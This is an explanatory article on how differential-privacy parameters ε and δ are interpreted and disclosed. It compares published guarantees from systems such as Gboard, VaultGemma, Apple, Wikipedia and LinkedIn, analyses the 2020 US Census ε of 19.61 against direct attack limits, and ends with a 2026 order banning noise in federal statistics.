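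The experts also disagreed about whether to tell the public about δ. One wanted it disclosed to guard against "people hiding things they are doing". Another thought there was enough consensus on δ that showing it might give people more information than they need, but warned that a system with a very large δ does not give the protection people think they are getting.

These positions are consistent only if everyone uses a tiny δ, and the experts' own suggestions make that doubtful. Only three of the 12 experts gave a view on who should see δ. All three considered it very important for technical readers, and one considered it somewhat important for the public. Eight of the ten who answered about ε considered it important for the public.

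### Evidence for particular misreadings

Specialists often warn about specific ways of misreading ε and δ, but researchers have measured few of these misreadings. The table separates what a survey has measured from what experts have argued or what appears in print.

| Misreading | How it makes the protection look | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy keeps stored data from hackers and police | Stronger than it is, in a central system | Measured by Cummings and colleagues |
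| A smaller ε is safer, whatever the privacy unit or δ | Stronger or weaker | Warnings from experts in *We Need a Standard*, plus one published mix-up over the unit |
| ε is a percentage or a linear score | Stronger, at large ε | Argued from the mathematics, not measured |
| The percentage calculated from ε is the chance of a leak | Weaker, at small ε | The notices tested by Franzen and colleagues invite it, but they did not measure it |
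| δ is the chance of a leak | Weaker, with Gaussian noise | In print, not measured |

ε is easy to mistake for a percentage because the two nearly match at small values. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make an output at most 10.5% more likely, so "10%" is nearly right. At ε = 1, the increase can be 172%, and at ε = 8 it can be about 298,000%. The expert who called everything from 1 to 10 medium privacy used one label for a range in which an attacker's odds can change by a factor of at most 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. Rough bands like this can be useful to specialists who know the limits each band covers, but they hide from newcomers how quickly the guarantee weakens as ε grows.

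These surveys don't show how common the mistake is. Cummings and colleagues gave people no numbers, and the other two research teams converted ε into odds or percentages before showing it to anyone. The studies show how people respond to translations of ε, but a reader of a company's privacy report may have to interpret the bare number.

The last misreading appears in a tutorial, *Differential Privacy Made Easy* (2022), which defines δ as the parameter that "tells the probability of privacy leak". This is accurate for thresholding, but a student who applied it to Gaussian noise would think the protection weaker than it is. One of the 12 experts similarly described δ as how much of someone's data could be exposed "in the clear", but limited this to the worst case.

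### Putting delta into words

None of these three surveys of lay readers varied or explained δ, so they are weak evidence of how people would interpret the guarantees that most large systems publish. It is unknown whether people would treat a δ of 10⁻⁵ as zero, care whether it was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, or see a tiny chance of complete exposure as worse than a larger chance of a small leak. The last question matters because the same δ can describe either.

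Medical research gives some reason to expect that readers will have difficulty with δ. Franzen and colleagues report that specialists in medical risk discourage the "1 in x" format because people easily misunderstand it, and advise caution with percentages below 1%. Franzen and colleagues' own notices avoided both problems because a risk calculated from ε is never below 50%. A δ of 10⁻⁵ is 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, so the most obvious ways to state it are ones these specialists warn about.

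Kazan and colleagues have proposed ways to describe approximate differential privacy to general and technical readers. They tell general readers that, with high probability, a well-informed attacker's belief about whether someone is in the dataset can change by at most a set amount. For technical readers, they add that the attacker may know everything about everyone else, and that larger values of ε and δ allow larger changes. They explain that a change beyond the set amount is impossible under pure differential privacy but possible, though unlikely, under the approximate version.

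These wordings rest on a theorem that avoids the common claim that the ε bound holds except with probability δ. The publisher first chooses a tolerable failure rate δ′, such as 1%, which must be larger than δ. The bound on the attacker's odds then holds with probability at least 1 − δ′, but with a slightly larger value in place of ε:

ε′ = ln((δ′ × e^ε + δ)/(δ′ − δ))

Kazan and colleagues apply this to the employee and the manager, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. At a failure rate of 1%, ε′ is almost exactly 0.1. With at least 99% probability, a manager who starts at 50% will therefore end up between about 48% and 52%. The range would be nearly the same with δ = 10⁻⁵, but with δ = 0.001 the upper limit would rise to 57%.

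One suggested wording for employees is that the manager's estimate is unlikely to change by more than 2%. The exact limit is 2.5 percentage points, and a hurried reader could mistake "2%" for the chance that the manager finds out. The wording also includes the promise that "your manager will not be certain", which is true of Gaussian noise but not of every mechanism with a positive δ. The employees in this example don't know what kind of noise the company uses.

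The wording for a general audience leaves out more, because it doesn't say how large the "set amount" is. At ε = 0.1, an attacker's confidence can rise from 50% to about 52%. At ε = 8, it can rise to 99.97%, and the same wording would still be true. Readers can judge the protection only if the publisher adds the figure, as Kazan and colleagues do for the employees.

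## What guidance asks for and what products and papers disclose

To judge a published ε, a reader needs to know at least δ, the privacy unit, the period the guarantee covers and the kind of noise. Official and academic guidance asks publishers for most of this information, but many publishers omit some of it.

### What the guidance asks for

The main official guidance is NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which Near, Darais and two NIST co-authors published in final form in March 2025. NIST explains that a lack of standards makes it hard to evaluate claims such as a vendor's promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The guidelines present the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid because the formal guarantee depends on other factors, including the privacy unit, the correctness of the software and the attackers the designers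 had in mind. They call common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice "privacy hazards".

In *Comment on “NIST SP 800-226”*, six university researchers (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) welcomed the draft's discussion of hazards but wanted more about what ε means, since specialists have no established consensus on it. They asked NIST to explain how ε, δ and ρ relate to the success of particular attacks, such as membership inference or record reconstruction. An organisation can either derive a limit on an attack's success from the parameters or run the attack and measure the result. The audits of image classifiers showed that these two methods can give very different answers for the same model, so an organisation that follows this advice should also say which method it used.

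Cummings and colleagues also doubted that the pyramid would help someone choose between two systems. They suggested that NIST fill in a pyramid for each system and compare them, and that it work through a full example of choosing the parameters. They warned that without good answers to such questions, organisations could "privacy wash" their systems with differential privacy, claiming protection while providing little.

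For machine learning, Ponomareva and colleagues had already published a detailed reporting list in *How to DP-fy ML*. Google's engineers followed it for Gboard, the company's phone keyboard, which uses small language models to suggest the next word. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how phones train these models on their own text and send only clipped updates to a server, which combines them and adds Gaussian noise. The paper's answers to the list are an example of a full report.

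| Item on the list | Answer for Gboard |
|---|---|
| Who adds the noise | Google's server, which users must trust |
| Uses of the data covered | One training run, but not the tuning of settings or the choice of the final model |
| Output covered | Every intermediate version of the model as well as the final one |
| Privacy unit | One device, with all its training text |
| Neighbouring datasets | One device's updates become zero |
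| Type of accounting | zCDP, plus a numerical calculation of ε and δ |
| Assumptions | Each device takes part a limited number of times, with a minimum gap |
| Formal statement | ρ from 0.25 to 1.86, or ε from 4.49 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ways to check | Google published its core code |

The values of ε and δ fill only one of the nine rows, and several other rows change what those values mean. For example, if someone's phone and tablet both take part in training, μ can double for that person, which multiplies ρ by four. For the model with ρ = 0.25, this would raise ρ to 1 and ε from 4.49 to about 9.6 at the same δ.

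The assumptions about participation explain why ε varies so much between languages. All the next-word models that Xu and colleagues tested had the same noise level. A phone could contribute at most twice to the US English model, which had ρ = 0.25, but up to eight times to the model for Portugal, which had ρ = 1.86. Google estimated that about 15 million devices were available for the US model and only 0.83 million for Portugal, so it had to reuse phones in Portugal more often.

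### Registries and labels

In 2019, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed an Epsilon Registry, in which organisations would document how they had implemented differential privacy. Readers could use it to look up many implementations, whereas a checklist helps them with a single report. Khavkin and Toch present their 2025 survey, *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, as support for the idea. Their table records the privacy unit, the definition of differential privacy, where the noise is added, the kind of noise, and the values of ρ, ε and δ.

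*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* is Ted's own catalogue, offered until a proper registry exists. Its main part includes only projects that have published both their parameters and their privacy unit. A separate list at the end covers projects that mention differential privacy without giving these details.

Khavkin and Toch also suggest a privacy label modelled on food nutrition labels, which they think practitioners could use to compare ε and δ across systems. The interviews for *We Need a Standard* were meant to inform this idea. The Gboard report suggests that such comparisons would be risky unless the label also showed the unit and the period, because readers couldn't tell from ε and δ alone whether two systems' values were comparable.

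### What organisations disclose

Khavkin and Toch reviewed 81 academic papers on applications and 42 sources on systems that companies, governments and non-profits had deployed. The median ε was 0.1 in the academic papers, 2.7 for companies, and 5.8 for governments and non-profits. Individual values in their table of deployments range from 0.1 to 35.62.

These medians are a poor guide to which kind of organisation protects people best. Khavkin and Toch converted the guarantees of systems that collect data repeatedly to an ε per day where they could, but left one-time releases, such as a census, unchanged. A company that uses ε = 2 every day therefore looks more private than an agency that uses ε = 5 once, even though the company's total, by simple addition, reaches 6 by the third day.

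Khavkin and Toch's table covers 43 uses of differential privacy. Nineteen have a positive δ, 20 have a δ of zero, and four have no published parameters. They left δ out of their main chart because its values were "low and indistinguishable", but the positive values in the table range from 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹ to 0.53.

The δ of 0.53 belongs to TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' tool for making tables from census data. For one query about a group of fewer than seven people, the table gives ε = 1.25 and δ = 0.53. These values would allow an attack to identify 53% of members without ever mistaking a non-member for a member. The actual risk depends on the noise, but ranking the systems by ε would put TableBuilder well ahead of most Gboard models and make its proven protection look much stronger than it is.

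Khavkin and Toch themselves treat ε as a linear score in one case. Microsoft researchers tested a method for suggesting email replies at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and the company then deployed it at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁷. Khavkin and Toch call this a 33% weaker guarantee, which makes the change look much smaller than it was. Judged by ε alone, the limit on the change in an attacker's odds rises from a factor of 20 to 55. That comparison also leaves out the effect of the larger δ. If the privacy loss is close to that of a single Gaussian mechanism, the deployed system would have an ε of about 4.9 at the original δ.

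Publishers often don't explain their choice of ε. Khavkin and Toch found no justification in 59% of the academic papers they surveyed, a quarter of the commercial deployments and two of the ten government and non-profit deployments. Another four of those ten chose their parameters to meet requirements fixed in advance, which in some of the surveyed systems meant a maximum error in the statistics. An ε chosen to meet an error limit reflects how accurate the statistics had to be and doesn't show that anyone judged the risk acceptable.

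Other disclosures leave out essential information. In Ted's list, Apple gives ε = 1 and δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a feature that selects photos, but no privacy unit. Google reports only that ε was "in the hundreds" for a model that helps Android users select text. The US Census Bureau's Opportunity Atlas, a dataset on economic mobility, has a stated ε of 8 and no δ. Its technical description mentions Gaussian noise, which needs a positive δ, so the stated guarantee is incomplete.

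A complete disclosure can also contain a mistake. Recurve, a company that analyses energy use, helped the electricity service OhmConnect share statistics from smart meters. The statistics used a random sample of 12.4% of customers, which strengthens the guarantee because an attacker can't be sure that the target was in the sample. Recurve's paper multiplied the original ε of 6.8 by 0.124 and reported 0.843. Ted points out that this shortcut is wrong and gives the correct formula:

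ε = ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)) = 4.72

The probability of an output can change by a factor of up to 898 if the target is in the sample, and doesn't change otherwise. Averaging over the two cases gives a factor of about 112, and the logarithm of 112 is 4.72. Multiplying ε by the sampling rate is roughly right only when ε is small. Here it gave a factor of at most 2.3, which made the protection look far stronger than it was. Ted adds that the sampling may not have been uniform, in which case the correct ε could be the original 6.8.

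### Five guarantees side by side

The table below lists five guarantees from different kinds of systems. VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released in 2025 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Apple had not published its parameters when Tang, Korolova and colleagues studied its system, so the Apple figures come from their 2017 paper, *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*.

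| System | ε | δ | Privacy unit | Period | Accounting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, US English | 4.49 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Device | One training run | zCDP, with a numerical conversion | Xu and colleagues |
| VaultGemma | 2.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Sequence of 1,024 tokens | One training run | Numerical calculation of the privacy loss distribution | Sinha and colleagues |
| Apple telemetry, 2017 | Up to 16 | 0 | One device's data for a day, across four features | One day, renewed daily | Addition | Tang and colleagues |
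| Wikipedia page views since 2023 | 0.72 | 10⁻⁵ | One user's data for a day | One day, renewed daily | zCDP with ρ = 0.015, converted | Ted |
| LinkedIn audience statistics | 34.9 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | One user, for each analyst | One month, renewed monthly | Cap on each analyst's queries | Ted |

Published lists give different values of δ for Gboard. Ted gives a range of ε from 0.69 to 10.61 at δ = 10⁻⁵. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) gives a range from 0.994 to 13.69 at Google's own value of δ, 10⁻¹⁰. Ted explains at the end of his page that he converts every zCDP guarantee to δ = 10⁻⁵ to make comparison easier, so both ranges describe the same protection.

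The choice of δ can determine whether a model meets a threshold for ε. Xu and Zhang write that an ε of 10 counts as reasonable in machine learning and an ε of 1 as strong, provided that δ is small. The model for Portugal has an ε of 13.69 at Google's δ, which is above 10, but would have an ε of about 9.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so Google's stricter δ makes the model look less private.

Even with ρ and δ fixed, ε depends on the conversion method. For the US English model, Google's numerical calculation gives an ε of 4.49, while Khavkin and Toch list 4.80. They also quote a common conversion formula, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), which gives 5.05. Google's figure is the tightest of the three, and the larger ones make the protection look slightly weaker than it is.

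VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 is not necessarily better than Gboard's 4.49, even though the two δs are almost equal. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Gboard's covers everything a device contributed. Like VaultGemma, the image classifier from the earlier sections, with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, protects one training example at a time, in this case a picture.

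Google's data pipeline could draw the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues count each repeated sequence as a separate privacy unit. If a short text appeared in seven sequences, the general conversion would give ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵. Someone whose writing filled 50 sequences would have an ε of 100, which is too large to set a useful limit. A reader who took ε = 2.0 as the guarantee for a person, or even for a document, could therefore greatly overestimate the proven protection.

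These conversions are pessimistic, and the experimental evidence is more encouraging. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but found it in all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy. But that test covers typical text, and an unusual or often repeated passage could be more exposed.

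VaultGemma's δ also looks loose by the usual rule that nδ should be much less than one. Its 13 trillion training tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so nδ is about 1.4. This matters little here because DP-SGD cannot fail catastrophically. Google also avoided the mismatch between shuffling and Poisson sampling by using a version of Poisson sampling with fixed batch sizes and a privacy calculation designed for it.

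To find the privacy parameters in Apple's software, Tang and colleagues had to decompile the code, trace it as it ran, and inspect the configuration files and the database of noisy records on a Mac. Each submission had an ε of 1 or 2, which is within the range common in research. But the software allowed a total ε of up to 16 per day across new words, emojis, links into apps and search hints. For someone who used the full allowance every day for 30 days, simple addition gives a total of 480. A reader who knew only the ε for each submission would greatly overestimate the protection over time.

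Apple later published ε values for single events, such as typing a new word. For word suggestions, Khavkin and Toch list ε = 8 per event, while Ted lists ε = 16 per day because a device could send two events a day. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared them without noticing the units could conclude that Apple had doubled or halved its protection.

Marketers can query statistics about LinkedIn users who engage with their content. Each query has an ε of 0.15, but an analyst's monthly allowance adds up to 34.9. Each analyst has a separate allowance, so two analysts who pooled their results would have a combined ε of 69.8 for the month by simple addition.

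Khavkin and Toch list ε = 4.8 for LinkedIn's job-market report on which companies are hiring. Ted lists 14.4, because LinkedIn publishes the report monthly and each edition covers three months of data, so one person's job change appears in three editions. The smaller figure makes a job change look better protected than it is.

### Comparing Wikipedia's 0.72 with Gboard's 4.49

The privacy guarantees for the Wikipedia page-view statistics and Gboard's US English model differ in δ, in the period they cover and in what they protect. The Wikipedia statistics are much more private by ε alone, but considering these differences one at a time changes the ranking.

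The two systems are easy to compare at the same δ because ρ is available for both. At Gboard's δ of 10⁻¹⁰, Wikipedia's ρ of 0.015 corresponds to an ε of about 1.0 instead of 0.72. This narrows the gap, but Wikipedia's ε is still lower than Gboard's.

The period each guarantee covers has a larger effect. Wikipedia's guarantee applies to a single day, and the ρs of successive days add up. For someone who reads Wikipedia every day, the total is 0.255 after 17 days, just above Gboard's 0.25. After 30 days it is 0.45, which gives an ε of about 6.2 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Gboard's ε is still 4.49 because it covers the whole training run, but a later model trained on text from the same phone would add its own privacy loss.

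Which guarantee is stronger therefore depends on what a person wants to hide. Wikipedia's daily guarantee protects a single visit to a page about a disease better than Gboard's protects the text on a phone, but it gives weaker protection to a habit of reading about the disease every day for a month. Ted makes the same point with two invented systems, one with ε = 0.2 per day and the other with ε = 3 per month. The daily system protects a single day better, but its guarantee for 30 days is ε = 6 by simple addition, so the monthly system protects a whole month better.

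Wikipedia's older statistics show that the privacy unit can change while ε stays the same. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, released page-view statistics for 2015 to early 2017 with ε = 1 for 300 views a day, and for early 2017 to early 2023 with ε = 1 for 30 views a day. For someone who viewed 300 pages in a day, the guarantee is ε = 1 in the older data and ε = 10 in the newer data, a difference that readers would miss if they compared only the two published values of ε.

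Two systems can also differ in what counts as a neighbouring dataset, which Ted's list does not account for in most entries. Xu and colleagues say their models have stronger guarantees than the 2020 US Census because every ρ is below the Census figure of about 2.6. But the Census Bureau defines neighbours by swapping one person's data, while Gboard uses a form of adding or removing a device. In a table of counts, a swap can change two cells instead of one, which doubles ρ for the same noise. By Gboard's definition, the Census figure would be about 1.3, which is lower than the Portuguese model's 1.86, so the published comparison overstates that model's privacy relative to the Census.

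### A privacy unit that the original paper left out

Google researchers published a study of movement in cities in 2019, using data with ε = 0.66 and δ = 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹. Both numbers are very small, but the paper didn't state the privacy unit explicitly. According to Ted, readers could have thought the guarantee covered all of a user's data. Other researchers pointed out the problem, and the original authors published a clarification.

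The unit of privacy was whether a given user made a trip from one particular area of about 1.3 square kilometres to another during one week. The guarantee therefore hides a single trip between two neighbourhoods much better than someone's movements as a whole.

If a person made ten different trips in a week, an attacker who starts with 50% confidence about one of them can reach at most about 66%, leaving aside the tiny δ. For all ten trips, the general conversion gives ε = 6.6, which raises the attacker's limit to 99.9%. The converted δ is still only about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁶, so readers who had the wrong unit could not have detected the mistake from δ, even though it was extremely strict.

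## The 2020 US Census and its epsilon of 19.61

In June 2021 the US Census Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 for the first detailed results of the 2020 Census. If ε limits how far an attacker's odds can change, this value permits a change by a factor of 328 million. The figure led critics to doubt that the Bureau was protecting people adequately. The noise the Bureau added protects people much more than the figure suggests, but the protection is still modest.

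### What the Bureau published

The results were the redistricting data, which states use to draw electoral districts. They give population counts by race, Hispanic origin and voting age, down to census blocks averaging about 50 people. Federal law forbids the Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person's answers. The Bureau adopted differential privacy after its own experiments showed that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the 2010 statistics and attach names to some of them.

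The Bureau's software, the TopDown Algorithm, first counts people and adds discrete Gaussian noise, a whole-number version of normally distributed noise, to the counts. Kifer and colleagues give the example of a table for Fairfax County that divides residents by voting age and 63 combinations of races, giving 126 counts. The table's share of the privacy budget is ρ = 0.0175. Replacing one person's record can lower one count by one and raise another by one, so this ρ requires noise with a standard deviation of √(1/0.0175), or about 7.6 people.

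The software then adjusts the noisy counts so that none is negative and the counts for smaller areas add up to those for the larger areas containing them. The ρ values for all the tables add up to about 2.56 for the person data and 0.07 for the housing-unit data, or 2.63 in total.

The Bureau raised its privacy budget from ε = 0.25 in a 2018 trial to 4.5 in 2020, 12.2 in April 2021 and finally 19.61, according to JASON's *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022), a review by independent scientists who advise the US government. It did so because users needed more accurate counts, especially for enforcing the Voting Rights Act. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics; July 1 Webinar* shows that most of the last increase went to counts of total population and of race by ethnicity, for block groups and larger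 areas.

These values of ε can't all be compared directly. The May 2020 version satisfied pure differential privacy with ε = 4.5, which allows an attack with a 1% false positive rate to reach a true positive rate of 90%. By September 2020 the Bureau had switched to zCDP, and that month's version also had an ε of 4.5, but converted at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.19, and Gaussian noise at that ρ limits the same attack to a true positive rate of about 4%. JASON's table lists 90% for both versions, which makes the later one look far less private than it was.

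### Where 19.61 comes from

The U.S. Census Bureau announced its decision in a press release, *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021). The 19.61 is the sum of 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing units, each converted from ρ at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. But the Bureau's budget document gives 17.44 for the two together. Terada and colleagues reproduced all these figures from the exact budgets in the Bureau's records and its published code.

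| Method | Persons | Housing units | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert each part, then add the εs | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |
| Add the ρs, then convert once | – | – | 17.44 |

Adding the εs overstates the total because, at a small δ, ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ. The housing data account for less than 3% of the combined ρ but almost 13% of the 19.61. If the combined ρ is converted to ε in one step, the housing data raise ε only from 17.14 to 17.44.

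Anyone who adds the εs must also add the δs, so the sum of 19.61 goes with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The pair that readers saw, ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, is a valid guarantee but looser than necessary, because the data satisfy ε = 17.44 at that δ. The difference of 2.17 multiplies the limit on the change in an attacker's odds by almost nine, from 37 million to 328 million.

Terada and colleagues also found that the unrounded parts add up to 19.62, so someone at the Bureau must have rounded them before adding. The Bureau seems to have added εs before. Its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (April 2021) gave that month's two budgets as the pairs (10.3, 1.9) and (4.0, 0.5), which add up to the 12.2 and 4.5 in JASON's table.

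Epsilon also depends on the conversion formula. The Bureau's scientists wrote that they had used a conversion by Bun and Steinke, but the code uses a tighter one by Canonne, Kamath and Steinke. Bun and Steinke's two formulas would have given an epsilon of 17.73 or 18.20 for the combined budget.

The choice of δ has a larger effect than any of this. The Bureau's δ of 10⁻¹⁰ is strict even for a country of 331 million people, since nδ is only 0.03. At the looser δ of 10⁻⁵ common in machine learning, the Bureau's formula gives an ε of about 12.7 for the same noise, so its caution about δ made its ε look worse.

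### How readers took the number

In June 2021, the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* described ε as a dial, with more privacy at lower settings and more accuracy at higher ones. It reported that the Bureau had settled on 19.61, "significantly higher" than in the earlier versions. The dial comparison gets the direction of the tradeoff right but suggests a linear scale, and the story gave no information about δ or the kind of noise.

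Terada and colleagues write that the figure raised doubts about the Bureau's privacy protection, and they cite as examples a 2022 article by Mueller and Santos-Lozada on errors in the counts of rural and non-White populations and a 2023 comment by Kenny and colleagues on evaluating the Bureau's system. Many data users already thought that the noise did too much damage. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* mentions significant distortions that users found in the demonstration data for small areas and for race and ethnicity. The large ε added the worry that the Bureau had distorted the counts and still failed to protect people.

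In a review the Bureau had requested, JASON used the published epsilon and delta to calculate a limit on how well an attack could succeed. The attacker is assumed to know that the true data are one of two datasets that differ in a single record. For example, the attacker might know everything about a block except whether one resident reported being Hispanic. A false positive occurs when the attacker concludes that the resident reported being Hispanic, but the resident did not.

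JASON calculated that the highest possible true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% is 0.999999997. It concluded that differential privacy at this level provides "little guaranteed uncertainty".

JASON knew that the pair might be a poor summary. It warned that the figure was not a tight bound for zCDP and that the actual success rate would be lower, but said it knew of no precise way to calculate that rate. It therefore tried other combinations of ε and δ that follow from ρ = 2.63, and the lowest limit it found on the success rate was 0.997. This is still close to certainty, so a reader who skipped the warnings would have concluded that varying δ made hardly any difference.

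JASON also wrote that ρ = 2.63 converts to ε = 19.61, although a single conversion gives 17.44. The mistake has almost no effect on the attack limit, which rounds to 100% with either value. JASON's main recommendation was that the Bureau set standards for acceptable risk and test them with realistic attacks, such as inferring the race of people whose race differs from that of most others in their block. That recommendation did not depend on the value of ε.

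### Direct limits on attacks

In an analysis published in September 2022, Kifer and colleagues calculated the limit from ρ, without going through ε and δ, and got 70% at a false positive rate of 1%. If the noise is Gaussian, the limit falls to 49%. Terada and colleagues repeated both calculations in November 2026 with the exact budgets.

| Starting point | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Source |
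|---|---|---|
| ε = 19.61, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.9999997% | JASON |
| ε = 17.44, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.999997% | Terada and colleagues |
| Best pair JASON found for ρ = 2.63 | 99.7% | JASON |
| ρ = 2.63, any kind of noise | 69.8% | Terada and colleagues |
| ρ = 2.63, Gaussian noise | 48.7% | Terada and colleagues |

All five rows describe the same published data. At a false positive rate of 10%, the last two limits rise to 96.2% and 84.4%.

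The 69.8% is a proven limit, the same limit that pure differential privacy sets with an ε of about 4.25 at the same false positive rate. The 48.7% is an estimate, because nobody has proved that ordinary Gaussian noise gives an upper limit for the Bureau's combination of discrete noise on millions of counts, but the evidence for it is good. Kifer and colleagues simulated the Bureau's actual noise a million times under each of two neighbouring datasets and found 49%. Gomez and colleagues report that a Gaussian guarantee fits the TopDown Algorithm very closely.

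Kifer and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an attacker's beliefs can change. Suppose the attacker knows everyone else's record and has realistic beliefs about the target's. For any particular version of the target's record, the probability that the published data make it at least e^x times as plausible is at most

e^(−(x + ρ)²/(4ρ))

where x must be greater than ρ. At ρ = 2.63, this gives a probability of at most 5% for a twentyfold increase and at most 0.7% for a hundredfold increase. Kifer and colleagues concede that such guarantees "do not appear to be strong". But someone who knew only that ε was 19.61 would have had to allow for an increase of up to 328 million times, with no indication of how rare even a hundredfold increase is.

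### Why the same guarantee gives such different limits

With Gaussian noise at ρ = 2.63, the privacy loss averages 2.63 and has a standard deviation of 2.29. An average loss changes the odds by a factor of about 14. A loss above 19.61 is more than seven standard deviations above the average and would occur in fewer than one run in ten trillion. The published ε has to be this large because δ is so small, so it describes outputs the Bureau will practically never produce.

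An attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% relies on much more common outputs. Epsilon and delta together put practically no limit on the success of such an attack, because they allow a mechanism that produces a privacy loss near 19.61 almost every time.

By searching over other pairs, JASON avoided the problem of the tiny δ, but converting ρ to ε and δ still lost information. The simpler of Bun and Steinke's formulas reproduces JASON's 0.997 with an ε of about 4.4 and a δ of about 0.74. Gaussian noise satisfies much better pairs. One, with an ε of about 2.7 and a δ of about 0.34, gives the exact limit of 48.7%. JASON could not have found this pair from ρ alone, because some other mechanisms with the same ρ do not satisfy it.

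The 69.8% comes from applying the definition of zCDP to the attack itself. An attack turns the published counts into a yes or a no without using the confidential data again, so it cannot increase the Rényi divergence, the distance that zCDP limits. The divergence between the attacker's answers under the two datasets is therefore also at most ρλ, for every order λ above 1. As λ approaches 1, the condition becomes

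t ln(t/α) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − α)) ≤ ρ

where t is the true positive rate and α is the false positive rate. With α = 0.01 and ρ = 2.63, t can be at most about 70.3%. Orders slightly above 1 lower the limit to 69.8%.

The remaining gap, between 69.8% and 48.7%, comes from what the analyst assumes about the noise. The 69.8% limit holds for every mechanism with ρ = 2.63, including one designed to expose a particular person, while the 48.7% limit holds only for Gaussian noise, whose privacy loss has a known distribution.

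Both of JASON's limits were true, since an attack that can catch at most half of its targets also catches at most 99.7% of them. But mistaking the loose limit for a measurement of the risk made the protection look much weaker than it is.

### How much protection remains

A true positive rate of 49% to 70% at a false positive rate of 1% is substantial. Suppose one resident in 100 has the answer an attacker is looking for. An attacker who accused residents at random would be right 1% of the time. At a true positive rate of 48.7%, about 33% of the accusations would be right, and at 69.8%, about 41% would be. The Census guarantee is also weaker than that of the image classifier with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false positive rate of 10%, the best attack has a true positive rate of 84% against the Census with Gaussian noise and 61% against the classifier.

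These limits assume an attacker who knows every other record in the country and can use every noisy count. A real attacker knows much less. In the Bureau's experiments, which JASON describes, attackers correctly re-identified 17% of people without noise and 8.2% at ε = 16. The attackers in the second test did not compensate for the noise, so a more skilful attack might do better.

The risk also depends on what the attacker wants to know. The overall ρ covers two records that differ in everything, including where the person lives. If the attacker already knows the person's state and county, the counts for those areas add nothing about location. Kifer and colleagues therefore recommend a separate calculation for each fact, such as a person's race or their block within a known neighbourhood.

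According to JASON's breakdown of the budget, about 32% of the ρ for persons went to counts of how many people in each state live in American Indian and Alaska Native areas. These counts are useless to an attacker who already knows the target's state and whether the target lives in such an area. As a rough estimate, leaving them out lowers the Gaussian limit at a 1% false positive rate from 49% to 33%.

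The guarantee is also weaker than the single figures suggest, because it covers the replacement of one person's record and so protects facts about a whole household less well. For a couple, the distance between the two normal distributions that the attacker has to tell apart can double. An attack with a false positive rate of 1% could then succeed up to 98.8% of the time.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the totals that the Bureau published without noise, which it calls *invariants*. The final list, announced in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Invariants Set for 2020 Census Data Products*, includes each state's population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and nursing homes. Terada and colleagues point out that the attack limits apply to the published data only when the two datasets being compared have identical invariants.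 If the invariants differ, an attacker can use them to identify the true dataset with certainty, whatever the value of ρ.

The budget of 2.63 covers only the redistricting data. The Bureau planned further tables from the same records, including a more detailed file on households, and each adds to the privacy loss. The Bureau sometimes called the redistricting budget "global", and JASON objected because the word could make the protection of the whole census look stronger than it is.

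### The 2026 order against noise

On 4 June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, banned both agencies from adding noise to their statistics. Under the order, DAO 216-26, they must rely on coarsening, which means publishing less detailed figures, for example by rounding numbers or combining groups. They may withhold figures only as a last resort.

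The ban covers much more than differential privacy. Dwork (2026) explains in *An American privacy emergency*, a guest post that other researchers in the field co-signed, that the ban also rules out swapping, in which the Bureau exchanges details between records. The Bureau had used swapping in the census since 1990 and had added noise to its Quarterly Workforce Indicators since 2002. Until the order, it planned to use differential privacy again in 2030.

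Dwork argues that coarsening cannot replace these methods for detailed statistics. In one of the post's examples, a town has one brewery and one bottling company, and the government publishes only their combined number of employees. Anyone who knows how many people work at the brewery can subtract that number from the total to find how many work at the bottling company.

Dwork attributes the order to political interest and says that it bypassed legally required procedures. As evidence of this motive, the post quotes the Center for Renewing America, founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director. The Center objected that differential privacy would make it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship status, even if the census asked about it. Dwork replies that the law requires the Bureau to conceal this kind of information.

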